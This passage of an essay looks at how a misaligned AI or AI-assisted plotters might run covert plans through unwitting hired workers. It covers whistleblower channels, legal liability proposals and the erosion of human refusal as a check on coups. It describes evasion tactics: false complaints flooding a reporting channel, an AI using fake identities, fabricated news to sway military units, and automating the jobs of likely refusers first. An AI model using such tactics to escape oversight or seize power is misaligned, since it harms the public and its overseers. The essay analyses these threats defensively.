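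People who suspect a breach of the AI Act can also use confidential reporting tools, including ones for whistleblowers, according to OPI, Greece's copyright organisation. These may help an engineer who has seen something wrong inside an AI company, but a machinist who thinks his customer is a small engineering firm would have no reason to look for them.

A shared channel that accepted reports about any suspicious job and grouped them by customer, account and delivery address would serve him better. His report might be alarming only when read alongside nine others. With the invented numbers used earlier, if the channel raised the share of reports that lead to action from 5% to 20%, the chance of exposing a three-year plan with 200 helpers would rise from 26% to 70%. With two helpers, the chance would rise only from 0.3% to about 1%.

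Such a channel would also collect suspicions about thousands of innocent customers, who would need protection from rivals and cranks. Using fake identities, as Mythos 5 did, an AI could file ten thousand false complaints about honest firms so that investigators never reached the true one. Requiring complainants to identify themselves would reduce this, but would also scare off some real witnesses.

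### When nobody meant to commit a crime

Companies would probably spend more on these checks if the law made them pay for the harm. Krook, working mainly from British law, asks who would be guilty if an AI organised a crime through hired workers. His introduction sets out three scenarios:

- A user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent commits a crime to reach it. Told to "make me lots of money", it hires people to set up a company and organise meetings, and the company is an illegal pyramid scheme.
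- The user is anonymous, so nobody can tell whether he ordered the crime or the agent went beyond his instructions.
- A user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire workers of their own, which spreads responsibility very thinly.

He also analyses a case in which one user deliberately gets past an AI's safeguards and another in which a group of users gives instructions without a clear leader.

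The pyramid scheme is the closest of the five to a hidden plan and shows the gap in responsibility most clearly. The user didn't intend a crime and the developer didn't foresee one, so if the workers are also innocent agents, no court can convict anyone.

Krook also counts how often each of four parties (the user, the AI, the developer and the worker) would be liable across the five scenarios. Of the 20 results, the party is clearly liable in one and not liable in nine, while the other ten depend on what the party knew, intended or neglected. This count makes the gap look wider than it is, because the AI, which current law cannot convict, accounts for five of the nine, and victims need only one guilty party in each case.

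He rejects punishing the AI itself. If a court banned one copy, its user could open a new chat window and start again, and a ban on the whole model would affect every other copy. He would rather put the responsibility on people and companies, partly through strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the accused meant harm or was careless.

For users, he proposes strict liability for dangers that have become common knowledge, and a new offence of knowingly bypassing an AI's safeguards. He compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who is responsible under Britain's Animals Act 1971 if it escapes and hurts someone. He admits the new offence could also apply to people who test safeguards for research.

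He proposes judging developers by their company's systems and policies, so that a company can't escape liability by showing that no single manager intended the harm. He would also make developers strictly liable for damage to society as a whole, under rules similar to those for a chemical factory that pollutes a river.

His proposal for workers is less clear. His introduction and conclusion call for strict liability for them as well, again for commonly known risks. But his section on workers describes a milder duty to take reasonable care, for example by asking questions before accepting a huge transfer of money. A worker who asked sensible questions and got convincing answers would be guilty under strict liability but not under the duty of care.

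Strict liability for workers would therefore punish people for being deceived. In the poisoned apple case that Krook retells, the mother who gave her child the apple, not knowing it was poisoned, might have been convicted. Strict liability would also make hidden plans harder to detect, because a machinist who expects to be punished whatever he knew has good reason to burn the drawing and say nothing. Krook points out that when the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, which tempts them to blame him. If they threaten him, they could lose their best witness, because, as Krook adds, the agent may have told him something about its instructions that nobody else could supply.

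It would be better to protect workers who promptly report a suspicious job, and to punish only those who knew or deliberately avoided finding out. Some guilty people would pretend to have been fooled. That is a real drawback, but courts already deal with it whenever a defendant claims ignorance.

Strict liability makes more sense for developers and for businesses that use agents, because they can buy insurance, keep records and limit what an agent may spend. A business liable for whatever its agent arranged would also be more likely to check whom the agent had hired. But liability works on a misaligned AI only through the people around it, since the AI has no money or freedom to lose. Liability also does nothing once a plan has gone so far that nobody can enforce a judgment, so its value lies in the precautions it leads people to take beforehand.

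### People who can refuse

Courts consider what a worker knew after the harm is done, but a worker who understands an order can also prevent the harm by refusing. Anyone who wants to seize power has traditionally needed many people to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this restrains governments. A government can't treat its soldiers and police, or their families, too badly, because the soldiers and police could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse particular orders.

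AI could remove this restraint by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. They worry about AI workforces loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most powerful systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their firm's newest model and start using it for their own ends.

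These plots have a person in charge, but a misaligned AI would also benefit from needing fewer people. The remedies would work less well against an AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, which would partly make up for the loss of soldiers who might have refused. This could stop a human plotter, but if the AI is the plotter, the laboratory would be relying on it to act against its own plan.

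People can refuse only what they understand, so compartmentalised work makes human refusal a weaker check, as it did at Oak Ridge. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see what he is doing even if he has been told nothing about the plan, but someone who rents a storage room for it can't see what the room is for. Human refusal therefore protects much better against open force than against the quiet preparations for it, and Bostrom's covert phase consists entirely of such preparations.

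Even soldiers who understand their orders consider what others will do when deciding whether to obey. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research into past coups to argue that whether military units comply depends partly on visible signs of control and on what they expect others to support. An AI that could fake messages and news reports might persuade each unit that the others had already joined. But an officer who can reach a trusted colleague by some other means could find out that they hadn't.

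Long before automation replaced everyone, it could remove most of the protection that human refusal provides. Suppose a takeover needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6% (0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times). If machines replace 50 of them, it rises to about 8%. If machines replace 90, it rises to about 60%, even though any of the remaining ten could still stop the plan. These numbers are invented, and soldiers influence each other's decisions, but the last few people provide much less protection than one might expect. A plotter could also choose which jobs to automate first, and would start with those held by the people most likely to refuse.

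Much physical work still needs people in 2026, as the errands on RentAHuman show, but management has been automated faster. Simet and Bacciarelli describe how companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and dismiss people, and how the practice has spread to cleaning, care work and translation. A human dispatcher might have asked why forty parcels were all going to the same address, but each courier sees only one of them.
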